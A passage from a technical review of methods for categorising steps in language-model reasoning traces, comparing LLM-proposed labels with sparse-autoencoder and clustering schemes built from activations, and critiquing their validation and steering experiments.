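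Their editing experiment is better evidence that the features describe reasoning. They calculated how strongly each feature correlated with correct answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Smaller Qwen3 models then summarized their own traces as lists of steps, added or removed steps to match the features that correlated with correct answers, expanded the lists back into full traces and answered from those. Accuracy rose by 3.3–5.7 points in three of the four models. In the fourth, summarizing lowered accuracy so much that the edited traces did worse than the originals, though still better than traces expanded from unedited summaries.

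Summarizing removes most of the original wording, so these gains are hard to attribute to phrasing. But the models followed the whole list of features at once, so the experiment can't show which features mattered. A feature that distinguishes a strong model also isn't necessarily useful. Qwen3-32B writes out molecular structures more often than smaller models do, but its odds of a correct answer are less than half as high when it does.

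### Free labels merged by hand

Unlike LOT, which compares whole traces, ReasonType categorizes individual steps. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping* as a way to decide when a model has reasoned long enough, and they describe its construction in more detail in *TRACES*.

The researchers collected traces on competition mathematics from two models and split them at blank lines, which gave 6,897 steps. They gave the steps to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to suggest labels for the different types of step, without giving it a list to choose from. It produced 162 labels for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 179 for QwQ-32B. The researchers then merged labels with similar meanings into 13 categories, including problem restatement, definition recall, formula substitution, exploration, self-talk, verification and final conclusion.

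The free tags suggest that GPT-4o-mini did more than match cue words. One of its tags for QwQ-32B was "Backward Calculation", which the researchers merged into verification. That tag would fit the step in the invented trace that a keyword rule misses, "Dividing back, 102 / 6 = 17".

The merging of tags is harder to defend. The researchers put the tag "Confirmation" under verification for one model and under self-talk for the other. GPT-4o-mini may have used the word differently for the two models, but the researchers' only stated criterion is that merged tags share a meaning. They also put "Plan of Action" under self-talk, so ReasonType has no separate category for planning. Bogdan and colleagues found in their experiments that planning sentences were among those with the largest effect on the final answer.

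To find out when a model could stop, the researchers asked it for its current answer after every step. In traces that ended correctly, the right answer first appeared about a third of the way through, on average. Restatements and recalled definitions were more common before that point, and verification and final conclusions after it. *TRACES* turns this into a stopping rule:

$$R_i = \frac{C_i}{C_i + E_i}$$

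$C_i$ is the number of restatement and recall steps among the first $i$ steps, and $E_i$ is the number of verification and conclusion steps. A small classifier labels each step as the model writes it, and the model has to answer once $R_i$ has been below a threshold for five steps in a row. Stopping early in this way cut token use by 20–50% on standard benchmarks with little loss of accuracy, although harder problems needed a more cautious threshold.

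So the scheme is useful, but its usefulness is little evidence that the 13 categories are the right ones. The stopping rule worked almost as well with the categories reduced to six, four, three or even two. A rule that stops after a fixed number of tokens also came close, though it requires knowing how long the model's traces usually are.

The researchers also argue for ReasonType by showing that a classifier can learn its labels but can't learn randomly shuffled ones. This shows that the labels depend on the text. If GPT-4o-mini had labelled every step containing "Wait" as verification, the classifier would have learned that too, probably more easily. A better test would compare the labels with people's judgements, and the researchers say they have not done this.

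### Clusters of proposed criteria

The merging can also be automatic. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read responses from three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models and name criteria on which reasoning strategies differ. Each criterion had two opposing patterns, such as "top-down" and "bottom-up". This produced 4,057 criteria. They converted the text of each criterion into a vector with an embedding model and clustered the vectors, choosing the number of clusters with a standard measure of cluster separation.

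The most central criterion in each of the six clusters became a dimension of the scheme. One dimension is whether the model develops ideas sequentially or in parallel. GPT-4o then wrote a rubric for each dimension and assigned every response to one side of it or the other.

Four people each judged the analysis of 25 responses. They found it reasonable in 92–97% of cases, depending on the stage, compared with 51% for an analysis using Gandhi and colleagues' four categories. But only one person rated each response, and an analysis can seem reasonable without being correct.

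The baseline also looks suspect. According to its labels, only 25–30% of the traces contained any verification, while about 70% contained backward chaining. But Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found that checks of intermediate steps were common in a group of models that also included QwQ-32B. The low rating may therefore be due more to poor labelling than to the categories. Lee, Kim and colleagues also conclude that the four categories hardly distinguish the models, but they recorded only whether each behaviour was present, and the LOT results suggest that counting how often each one occurred would have made a large difference.

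The two methods also seem to give different results on model size. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters have nearly identical profiles, whereas LOT can easily tell a small Qwen3 model from a large one. The model families differ, but the methods do too, since LOT searches for whatever separates two models, including faults such as circular reasoning. A small model that reasons in circles and a large one that doesn't could both be labelled "top-down" and "sequential".

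### What the reading model brings with it

A language model that proposes categories has been trained on a great deal of writing about reasoning, including the theories behind fixed schemes, and its prompt may also include ideas from those theories. The examples of reasoning behaviours in the LOT prompt are exactly the four categories of Gandhi and colleagues, which later serve as LOT's baseline. The annotator model is told to use them "only as guidelines", but they still make its list of categories less independent of earlier theory than the word "open" suggests.

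The form of the prompt also matters. Lee, Kim and colleagues asked for pairs of opposites, which may be why their scheme has a dimension for whether verification is driven by data or by hypotheses, but none for whether the model verifies anything. They also found that ordinary and reasoning models yielded very similar criteria, while safety questions yielded quite different ones, such as whether a response prevents risk or engages with it. They conclude that the criteria depend more on the benchmark than on the model. The scheme has the advantage of adapting to a new domain. But if ordinary and reasoning models yield almost the same criteria, GPT-4o may be describing how one could approach such questions more than what a particular model did.

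Another run might also divide the behaviours differently. Chen, Mao and colleagues ran LOT five times on one pair of models and got 93 features, which they grouped into 17 themes. Most of the themes appeared in at least four runs. This suggests that chance variation is limited, but every run used the same annotator model and so would share its biases. The models used for all these schemes are also old by now, though researchers still edit newer models' proposals by hand. In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro suggested common error patterns, and people refined them after reading some of the traces.

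### Whether text is enough

Researchers who work from text can study models whose activations are unavailable. This advantage is limited because many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning. Belkhiter and colleagues studied only open models for this reason.

The most direct comparison between reading text and using SAE features comes from ordinary chat responses. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding differences between pairs of models. In the first, a language model compared the responses and summarized recurring differences. In the second, a separate model with an SAE read the responses, and the researchers looked for features that were active more often on one model's text. The two methods' descriptions were about equally accurate on new data, but the language model's were more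 abstract. For example, the language model described one version of Gemini as using tables to organize information, while the SAE method described it as using more pipe and hyphen characters.

This supports the view that a reader can get beyond surface details, at least for style and content. The SAE worked on a reader's activations, not those of the models being compared, so the result doesn't show how useful activations are in general. Neither method detected that one model had been trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely showed in the responses.

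Methods that use text can also group traces by topic. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) reports that when researchers clustered traces by word statistics, a single topic dominated 81.8% of the clusters, compared with 36.9% when they clustered the model's activations. Defenders of text can reply that a language model, unlike a word count, can follow instructions about what to ignore. *FlowBalance* (2026), for example, prompts a model to treat solutions that differ only in notation, wording or length as the same strategy.

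Common ways of validating a scheme don't test whether the model ignores wording. *ReasonOps* (2026) describes seven "operators", such as inferring and backtracking, which come from unsupervised clustering and recur across 12 models. It checked them by having language models sort new stretches of text into the seven groups. These judges received each group's 12 most typical phrases along with its description, so they could have done well by matching phrases. A stricter test would withhold the phrases and use reworded steps, so that a judge could succeed only by recognising what each step does.

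## The case for categories derived from activations with a small sparse autoencoder

Categories based on text depend on what a reader notices, whether the reader is a person or a language model. In 2025, Venhoff and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1 traces and wrote six categories. In their 2026 paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they used an SAE to find the categories instead. They object that inspecting traces by hand is "inherently subjective and may overlook subtle or distributed reasoning patterns". They also want to avoid the assumptions a language model would bring if it proposed the categories.

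A model computes each new token from its activations, so any distinction that affects what it writes next must be present in them. If a model handles recalling a law differently from checking a result, the two kinds of sentence should have different activations, even if a reader would overlook the difference. Activations also reflect the earlier text, so "Dividing back, 102 / 6 = 17" could have a different activation as a check than as a fresh calculation. A scheme built on such differences might include categories that no psychologist would have thought of, and leave out some that matter for people but not for the model. Zhang and colleagues make a similar case, and assume that each basic reasoning behaviour corresponds to a direction in activation space.

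But activations also differ with topic and wording. Venhoff and colleagues try to solve this by allowing only a few categories, so that the categories capture only the broadest differences between sentences.

In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that other clustering methods or hand-designed categories "would likely work similarly" for their main purpose, finding out what reasoning training adds to an ordinary model.

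### From exam questions to 60 autoencoders

The paper covers nine reasoning models. Four are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and four are Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, which come from applying reinforcement learning directly to ordinary models. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training. The traces come from 12,102 prompts in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in subjects such as law, medicine and physics. They contain 430,122 sentences, or about 36 per prompt.

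Venhoff and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations averaged over each sentence, with $k = 3$ because they assumed that a sentence belongs mainly to one category and at most to three. They didn't know which layer would work best or how many categories to look for, so they tried six layers (9, 18, 27, 36, 45 and 54 in the 64-layer models) and ten dictionary sizes, from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. They trained a separate SAE for each combination, or 60 per model.

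Training runs for up to 300 passes through the sentences and stops early after ten passes without improvement. After every update, it rescales the decoder vectors to a fixed length, so an entry's score gives the size of its contribution to the reconstruction.

### Why so small a dictionary works like clustering

The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, divides activations into $n$ groups $R_1, \dots, R_n$ and represents every member of a group by the group's average, $\nu_i$. It looks for the groups that make this total error smallest:

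$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{x \in R_i} \lVert x - \nu_i \rVert_2^2$$

A Top-K SAE is also trained to minimise a squared error, but it rebuilds each activation from several vectors at adjustable strengths. If it could use only one vector per activation, always at the same strength, it would be doing k-means. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) show in *SplInterp* that SAEs generalise k-means.

They also describe how a Top-K SAE divides up the activation space. Each region contains the activations that share the same $k$ active entries, so there are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible regions, or 455 with 15 entries and $k = 3$. When Venhoff and colleagues need a single label, they take the entry with the highest score, which reduces the 455 regions to 15. The theorem of Budd and colleagues also covers this case. Each of the 15 regions has a centre and contains the points closest to it, after a fixed adjustment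 for each centre is added to the squared distances. Without these adjustments, the regions would be the kind that k-means produces.

An SAE uses the same entries in every region, so it may rebuild the activations less accurately than a method that first clusters them and then fits separate directions within each cluster. But a researcher can name an SAE entry because it keeps its meaning everywhere, while the other method's numbers would mean something different in each cluster.

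The choice of $k$ also affects what the entries represent. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) introduced the Top-K design and tested it on images of handwritten digits, with a dictionary of 1,000 entries. At $k = 100$ the entries represented small local details, and at $k = 40$ they represented longer strokes. At $k = 10$, which Makhzani and Frey considered too sparse, the entries were so global that they no longer divided a digit into parts. With a low $k$, early training also assigned single entries to whole groups of images, much as k-means does. Venhoff and colleagues want a similar result, in which an entry represents a type of sentence rather than part of one.

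They expect the small dictionary to find "the most fundamental dimensions of reasoning variation rather than incidental linguistic features". An SAE with 16 million entries, like the one for GPT-4, can have an entry for a rare word. With only 15 entries for 430,122 sentences, each entry has to be useful for tens of thousands of sentences on average, and one for a rare word would reduce the reconstruction error in only a few. Averaging the activations over each sentence also weakens the influence of any one word.

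This reasoning works for rare words and small details, but less well for stock phrases such as "Okay, so I need to figure out", which open many traces, or for subject matter, which can affect every token in a sentence. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the directions SAEs find explain variance but may not cause a behaviour, and they use a separate procedure to find steering vectors for their later experiments.

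### One sentence from activation to category

Suppose each activation has only five numbers, the dictionary has four entries, and "Dividing back, 102 / 6 = 17" consists of four tokens. The table gives invented activations with the offset $b$ already subtracted. The column headings only make the example easier to follow, since real directions are spread over many numbers and come without names.

| Token | Arithmetic | Checking | Concluding | Restating | The word "back" |
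|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| back, | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 102 / 6 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| = 17 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The four dictionary entries correspond to the first four columns, so the encoder gives them scores of 2.0, 1.4, 0.5 and 0.1. TopK keeps the three highest and sets the last to zero:

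$$z = (2.0,\; 1.4,\; 0.5,\; 0)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the average as (2.0, 1.4, 0.5, 0, 0). The reconstruction error is $0.1^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.17$. Most of it comes from the word "back", which has no entry and is the kind of detail Venhoff and colleagues hope the autoencoder will discard.

The sentence goes into the arithmetic category because that category has the highest score, 2.0. The SAE also detects the check, with a score of 1.4, but the single label doesn't show it. If the model had written "Dividing back confirms it", with no equation, the checking entry would probably have scored highest. So sentences with the same purpose can get different labels depending on how many of their tokens are numbers.

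### How the clusters get their names

For each cluster, Venhoff and colleagues collect the 100 sentences that activate the entry most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same cluster. They give both sets to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which writes a short title and a description of what belongs in the category and what doesn't. The random sentences help because the strongest examples alone can make a mixed cluster look more uniform than it is.

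The prompt is less neutral because it describes the sentences as a cluster "based on their similar role or function in the reasoning process", which is what needs to be shown. If the sentences in a cluster shared only a topic, such as contract law, o4-mini would still have to find a function for them. When a person named one model's clusters independently, some of the names described subject matter rather than function.

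The prompt also has an optional section for five example categories. Venhoff and colleagues seem to have used it, because most of their published descriptions exclude items from the same short list: hypotheses, uncertainty, plans, assumptions and definitions. An SAE can't produce these exclusions. The written definitions, which other researchers would use to apply the scheme, therefore depend on preconceived ideas about the categories, even though the grouping of the sentences doesn't.

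### Three scores and an elbow

To choose among the 60 SAEs, Venhoff and colleagues score each resulting scheme in three ways. GPT-4.1-mini does the judging for all three.

The consistency score tests whether the descriptions are good enough to sort sentences. GPT-4.1-mini reads a category's title and description, then decides for each of a set of sentences whether it belongs. Some of the sentences come from the category and some from outside it. The score is the average over all categories of

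$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of accepted sentences that really come from the category and $R$ is the share of the category's sentences that the judge accepts. If the judge sees ten sentences of each kind and accepts eight from inside and two from outside, then $P$, $R$ and $F_1$ are all 0.8.

To measure completeness, GPT-4.1-mini rates how well a sentence fits its assigned category, from 0 to 10. The SAE assigns every sentence a category even if none is suitable, so low ratings can show that the scheme lacks a category it needs. A vague category description would score well on completeness because almost any sentence fits it, but it would score badly on consistency because the judge would accept too many sentences from outside the category.

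Independence measures how distinct the categories are. GPT-4.1-mini rates the similarity of every pair of category descriptions from 0 to 10, and the score is the share of pairs rated below 5. A scheme with 15 categories has 105 pairs, so three pairs of near-duplicates would lower the score only from 1 to 0.97.

Venhoff and colleagues first tried to measure independence using the cosine similarity between the SAE's decoder vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It was near 1 for every configuration, so it couldn't help them choose one, and they compared o4-mini's descriptions of the clusters instead. The high similarity casts some doubt on the idea that each entry represents a separate mechanism, though the decoder vectors may all share a large component common to every sentence, with the useful differences added to it. The independence score now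 measures how much the descriptions differ, so two similar clusters could pass if their descriptions were different enough.

The combined score is the average of the three scores after each is rescaled within a model, with 0 for that model's worst configuration and 1 for its best. A high combined score means that an SAE did well compared with the other 59 for the same model. It gives little information about how good the scheme is in absolute terms, or whether one model has clearer categories than another.

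Larger dictionaries often scored well, but Venhoff and colleagues found an "elbow" at between 10 and 20 categories, after which adding more brought little improvement. They chose sizes around this point to keep the number of categories manageable. The nine published schemes have between 5 and 15 categories, and eight of them have 10 or 15. This makes 10 to 20 categories a reasonable size for a scheme that GPT-4.1-mini can apply, but it doesn't show that the models have that many reasoning mechanisms.

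None of the three scores tests whether a category is about reasoning. An accurately described cluster of sentences about contract law could do well on all of them. This concern is more serious because Heap and colleagues, whom Budd and colleagues cite, found that SAE features from a language model with random weights got interpretability scores very similar to those from a trained model. That experiment used conventional SAEs, and nobody seems to have repeated it with small SAEs trained on activations averaged over each sentence.

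### The scheme for a 32-billion-parameter model

Venhoff and colleagues selected an SAE with 15 entries at layer 27 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table lists all 15 categories, with shortened versions of o4-mini's descriptions and the published example sentences.

| Category | What its sentences do | From the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Problem Framing | restate the question, recall relevant background | "Okay, so I need to figure out what directly determines…" |
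| Stating Given Problem Data | list values from the question | "mass of argon is 12.0 grams" |
| Memory Retrieval | recall facts | "I think they produce a clear fluid" |
| Recalling Scientific Laws and Formulas | state laws, units and definitions | "the ratio of stress to strain" |
| Recalling Formulas | write out a standard equation | "q_w = Q / A" |
| Stating Legal Rules | state legal doctrines and tests | "That sounds like a knowing false statement" |
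| Computational step initiation | announce a calculation | "Let me compute this step by step." |
| Evaluating Expressions | carry out small logical or algebraic steps | "1 goes to 2, 2 goes to 3" |
| Intermediate Numerical Computations | do arithmetic and convert units | "1.38 * 273 is approximately 376.74" |
| Inferring Causal Effects | derive a consequence from a change | "they'll borrow less" |
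| Proposing Explanations | suggest a reason or interpretation | "Maybe also mention how emotions can help" |
| Enumerating additional factors | add something else to consider | "I should also consider the impact on inflation." |
| Expressing Uncertainty | admit doubt or gaps in knowledge | "I'm not 100% sure" |
| Verifying Intermediate Results | confirm or question the last step | "Hmm, that seems correct." |
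| Drawing Conclusions | state the final result | "So, in conclusion, the overall order…" |

Most of these are recognisably things a solver does, which counts in favour of the method, since the SAE was given no description of what a solver does. But the categories are uneven. Four are for recalling something and three are for calculating. "Recalling Formulas" overlaps heavily with "Recalling Scientific Laws and Formulas". "Stating Legal Rules" looks like a topic, and its example sentence applies the law on fraud to a particular dispute without stating any rule. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their schemes lean towards mathematical reasoning and often have several entries for numerical work, even though the questions cover many subjects.

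### Comparison with four hand-made categories

The four behaviours in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* are a useful comparison because Gandhi and colleagues chose them for theoretical reasons and showed that they affect learning. The next table gives the closest category to each behaviour in the three 32-billion-parameter models.

| Hand-made category | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | ORZ-32B | QwQ-32B |
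|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Verifying Intermediate Results | none; Evaluating Options is closest | Meta-Cognitive Check-ins, in part |
| Backtracking | none | none | none |
| Subgoal setting | Computational step initiation and Problem Framing, in part | Problem Decomposition; Structuring Problem-Solving Steps | Articulating the Next Reasoning Goal |
| Backward chaining | none | none | none |

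The distilled model also has a verification category, but a narrower one. Gandhi and colleagues define verification as comparing a result with what the solution requires. The discovered category consists of brief verdicts such as "That seems right", which may or may not follow a real comparison. Checks by calculation, like "Dividing back, 102 / 6 = 17", probably fall into one of the arithmetic categories, as in the worked example. QwQ's "Meta-Cognitive Check-ins" category is further from Gandhi and colleagues' definition because it includes both "Wait, let me confirm" and "Let me think". ORZ-32B has a category for judging possible answers against the question but none for checking its own results.

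None of the nine schemes has a separate category for backtracking. The closest is "Reevaluation Signals" in the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, a category of sentences that question the last claim, such as "Wait, but wait." *Apriel-Reasoner* counts a step as backtracking "only if it reverses course", so a doubt that doesn't change the reasoning wouldn't count. Changing course often takes more than one sentence, so it is hard to find by clustering single sentences.

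The activations contained a direction related to backtracking, but the SAEs didn't give it an entry. In their 2025 paper, Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels to find a steering vector for backtracking in smaller distilled models, and the 2026 paper includes the same models. Backtracking may be too rare to get an entry. An entry for a rare behaviour, like one for a rare word, reduces the total error very little, so the small dictionary that is supposed to filter out incidental wording can also filter out uncommon reasoning operations.

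Subgoal setting is the behaviour that reappears most clearly. *Apriel-Reasoner* defines it as proposing an intermediate target before working on it, and ORZ-32B has two categories like this. One contains sentences such as "Let's break down the problem step by step." The other is mostly headings, such as "### Step 5: Properties of Copper", so it may reflect formatting as much as planning. In the distilled model, the closest category covers only statements that a calculation is about to begin.

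Backward chaining is also missing from all nine schemes, but this may be because of the questions. Gandhi and colleagues studied Countdown, where the target number is given and the model can work backward from it. Many exam questions provide no comparable target. Backward chaining is also hard to distinguish from subgoal setting by wording alone. The sample phrase for subgoal setting begins "To solve this, we first need to", and the one for backward chaining begins "To reach the target of 75, we need". The smallest ORZ model has a category for sentences of the form "To … we need to", which could contain both.

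### What the discovered schemes add

Most of the 15 categories in the distilled model have no counterpart among the four behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues were looking for departures from step-by-step reasoning, so they left out the ordinary steps of recalling facts, calculating and stating results. But few of these categories are new. Venhoff and colleagues' hand-written list already included initialization, adding knowledge and estimating uncertainty, and Schoenfeld's scheme covers reading the problem and carrying out a plan.

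"Enumerating additional factors" is a better candidate for a discovery. Its sentences widen the analysis ("I should also consider…") without proposing an answer or expressing doubt. Similar categories appeared in two of the other distilled models and in QwQ-32B, but in none of the four ORZ models, which had no examples of another model's reasoning to learn from. Models may pick up this habit by imitation.

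QwQ-32B also has a category called "Speculating answer choices", in which the model guesses at the options for a multiple-choice question. The example sentence contains the phrase "the options were not given here". Venhoff and colleagues seem to have left the options out of the prompts, so the SAE found a reaction to their experimental setup. The behaviour is real, but we learn little from it about how the model reasons in general.

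The category's name may also be wrong. When Venhoff and colleagues used the same SAE in steering experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no answer options, this category still accounted for 17% of the positions where they steered. It may cover any tentative suggestion that begins with "maybe" or "alternatively". Part of the mismatch could arise because they trained the SAE on averages over whole sentences but applied it to single tokens in these experiments.

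## Other methods that find categories in activations

Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence and allowed at most 50 categories. Researchers who use a different unit of text or number of categories find different categories. RISE, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, uses an SAE with 2,048 entries and one activation per step, taken at the line break that ends the step. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) assign every token to one of 50 clusters. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use whole steps but try to remove whatever a step shares with the text before it.

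| | RISE | AlgoTrace | Step-level SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | line break after a step | single token | step, given the steps before it |
| Layer | final layer in the main tests | layer 17 of 40 | final layer of a retrained model |
| Number of categories | 2,048 features | 50 clusters | 896 or 2,048 features |
| Naming | GPT-5 labels; output entropy | people and GPT-4o | Gemini-3-Pro, from text patterns |
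| Main test | scale a direction and count reflection steps | inject a vector and count signs of the behaviour | predict properties of the step; decode it in another context |

### RISE: 2,048 features at the line break

Zhang and colleagues trained their SAE on traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote for 500 mathematics questions. They didn't fix the number of active entries. Instead, each active entry adds to the loss:

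$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ is its reconstruction, $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active entries in $z$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active entry.

Zhang and colleagues consider a dictionary of 2,048 features small, because reasoning behaviours are simpler than language as a whole. But it is 40 times the size of the largest one Venhoff and colleagues tried, and too large for anyone to name the features one by one. So Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 label each step as reflection, backtracking or other, then looked up which features were most active on the steps in each class. Although the SAE learned its features without labels, people chose which behaviours to look for.

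The position of the activation probably affects the results more than the size of the dictionary. Features from a line break are likely to reflect how the next step begins, for example with "Wait" or a number, especially at the final layer. GPT-5's label, however, describes the step that has just ended. The two may correlate if the model tends to reflect for several steps in a row.

### What the recovery theorem assumes

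To justify using an SAE, Zhang and colleagues present a theorem about activations of the form

$$h = Wa + \varepsilon$$

The columns of $W$ are the true behaviour directions, $a$ gives the strength of each one, and $\varepsilon$ is bounded noise. At most $k$ directions are active at once, each with a strength of at least $\alpha$. No two directions have a cosine similarity above $\mu$, and $k$ must be small compared with $1/\mu$. According to the theorem, an SAE trained on enough data under these conditions learns the true directions, but not their order or length, at any local optimum of its training.

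The proof identifies the active directions by comparing $h$ with every true direction and keeping those that match well enough. With noise of size at most $\sigma$, this works if

$$\alpha\big(1 - (2k-1)\mu\big) - 2\sigma > 0$$

With ten active directions and no noise, every pair would need a cosine below 1/19, or about 0.05. The bounds behind this inequality also assume that all active directions are equally strong. In a real activation, the topic direction could be much stronger than the checking direction, and directions that only resemble the topic could then match the activation better than the checking direction does.

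The proof also differs from actual training. It shows that some encoder selects the right directions, then keeps that selection fixed and finds the best decoder for it. A real SAE has to learn the encoder and decoder together, and the proof doesn't rule out that it learns a different dictionary. Even if every condition held, the recovered directions could include ones for topic and wording.

Nobody can observe the true directions, so Zhang and colleagues checked the conditions on similarity and sparsity using the directions their SAE had learned. They argue that these are a reliable substitute because the reconstruction error is low. But the check would be unreliable if the SAE had learned the wrong directions, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that this can happen. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some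 much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but the Top-K SAE recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%.

Their test is harder than the case in the theorem, because 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions can't all be very different from each other. But they found something similar on real language models, where SAEs whose decoder vectors had to stay close to random starting values still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that RISE found the right directions.

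### Why reflection and backtracking overlap

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the features for reflection, backtracking and other steps separate, using the silhouette score. For each feature, the score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is here its average distance to the other features in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

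The scores generally rose in later layers, dipped slightly near the end and recovered at the final layer. Because Zhang and colleagues rescaled the scores across layers, we can compare layers but can't tell how distinct the groups are overall. The groups also come from GPT-5's labels, so a high score means that the features fit those labels. An algorithm working without the labels might not have found reflection as a group.

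Reflection and backtracking were both fairly distinct from other steps but not from each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's representations of the two overlap. This is plausible, since a model often doubts a result just before it changes its approach, but the SAE could also have merged them. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with 11 active entries learned the features exactly, but one with five mixed correlated features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that stronger correlations improved reconstruction but made the learned features slightly worse at detecting the true ones. In RISE, the number of active entries depends on $\lambda$, and nobody knows what the right number is.

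Looking up the most active feature can also pick the wrong one. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which the SAE shrinks the strongest true feature so much that a weaker one becomes the most active. If that happened in RISE, a step labelled as reflection would be matched to the wrong feature.

The SAE's features also varied with the length of the response. In middle and late layers, the features most active in responses under 1,000 tokens formed a separate group from those most active in responses over 8,000. Long responses may well contain more reflection, so some features that look like reflection may partly indicate the length of the response, which doesn't describe what a step does.

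### Steering with the reflection vector

To test the features, Zhang and colleagues discarded those that were active for several behaviours and averaged the remaining reflection features into one vector, $w$. They then changed the component of the activation along $w$ at the end of each step. Their printed formula is

$$h' = h - \alpha\, w(w^\top h)$$

where $\alpha$ now stands for the strength of the intervention. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the average number of reflection steps changed as follows.

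| $\alpha$ | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

These numbers don't fit the formula. With the minus sign, a positive $\alpha$ weakens the reflection component, so reflection should become rarer, but it became more common. An example elsewhere in the paper uses a plus sign for positive steering, which does fit:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, w(w^\top h)$$

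With this sign and a vector of length 1, setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the component completely. Reflection fell by only 19%, so most reflection doesn't depend on this direction at the line break.

The vectors also worked outside mathematics without retraining. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, positive steering raised the number of reflection steps from 53.2 to 62.8, and negative steering lowered it to 45.4. On KnowLogic, a test of commonsense and logical reasoning, the number rose from 35.6 to 51.0 with positive steering and fell to 26.0 with negative steering. Backtracking changed in the same way when steered with its own vector.

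The categories Zhang and colleagues found could still be tied to wording. A change at the final layer can directly affect only the next token, because no layers come after it. At a line break, that token is the first one of the next step. Zhang and colleagues may therefore only have made the model begin more steps with words like "Wait", after which it continued as it normally would.

### Is confidence a new behaviour?

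In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues say that SAEs can discover "novel behaviors beyond human supervision". Their example is confidence. They measured it by entropy, which is high when the model considers many next tokens plausible and low when it strongly favours a few:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. They gave each of the 2,048 features a weight, added the weighted features to the activations, and adjusted the weights to minimize the entropy. The features with the largest weights became the confidence vectors.

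On AIME25, steering with confidence reduced the average number of reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and of backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question. Steps began less often with "Wait" or "Alternatively" and more often with numbers.

This is a strong effect, but it's hard to call it a discovery. Zhang and colleagues chose entropy in advance because other researchers had shown that it matters for reasoning, and then searched for features that reduce it. The result also looks a lot like less reflection and backtracking, and they note that the confidence features partly overlap with the features for those behaviours. A better test of discovery would be to examine features chosen without using a label or target and find a behaviour that nobody had thought of.

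On GPQA, positive steering with the confidence vector raised the number of reflection steps from 53.2 to 61.4, and negative steering lowered it to 37.3, though more confidence should reduce reflection. The steering formula may explain this, because it scales the component the activations already have along the vector. If activations at line breaks usually point away from confidence, strengthening that component would make the model less confident.

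The vectors may still be useful. When Zhang and colleagues learned a separate mix of the top three confidence vectors for each question, accuracy rose by up to 4.66 percentage points and the model used 13.69% fewer tokens.

### AlgoTrace: Clusters of single tokens

Lippl and colleagues mostly studied the Traveling Salesperson Problem, in which the model has to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. A simple strategy, the nearest-neighbour heuristic, is to always go to the closest unvisited city. They compared Microsoft's Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained further on reasoning. They applied k-means with 50 clusters to the activations of individual tokens at layer 17 of Phi-4. They also ran Phi-4 on the text that Phi-4-Reasoning had written, so the clusters for that text show how Phi-4 represents it, which may differ from how Phi-4-Reasoning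 does.

The number of clusters was set to 50 because adding more reduced the clustering error only a little. The choice of layer mattered more than the number of clusters. Clusters from middle layers reflected differences in strategy, such as trying every route or guessing one, while clusters from late layers mostly separated the two models.

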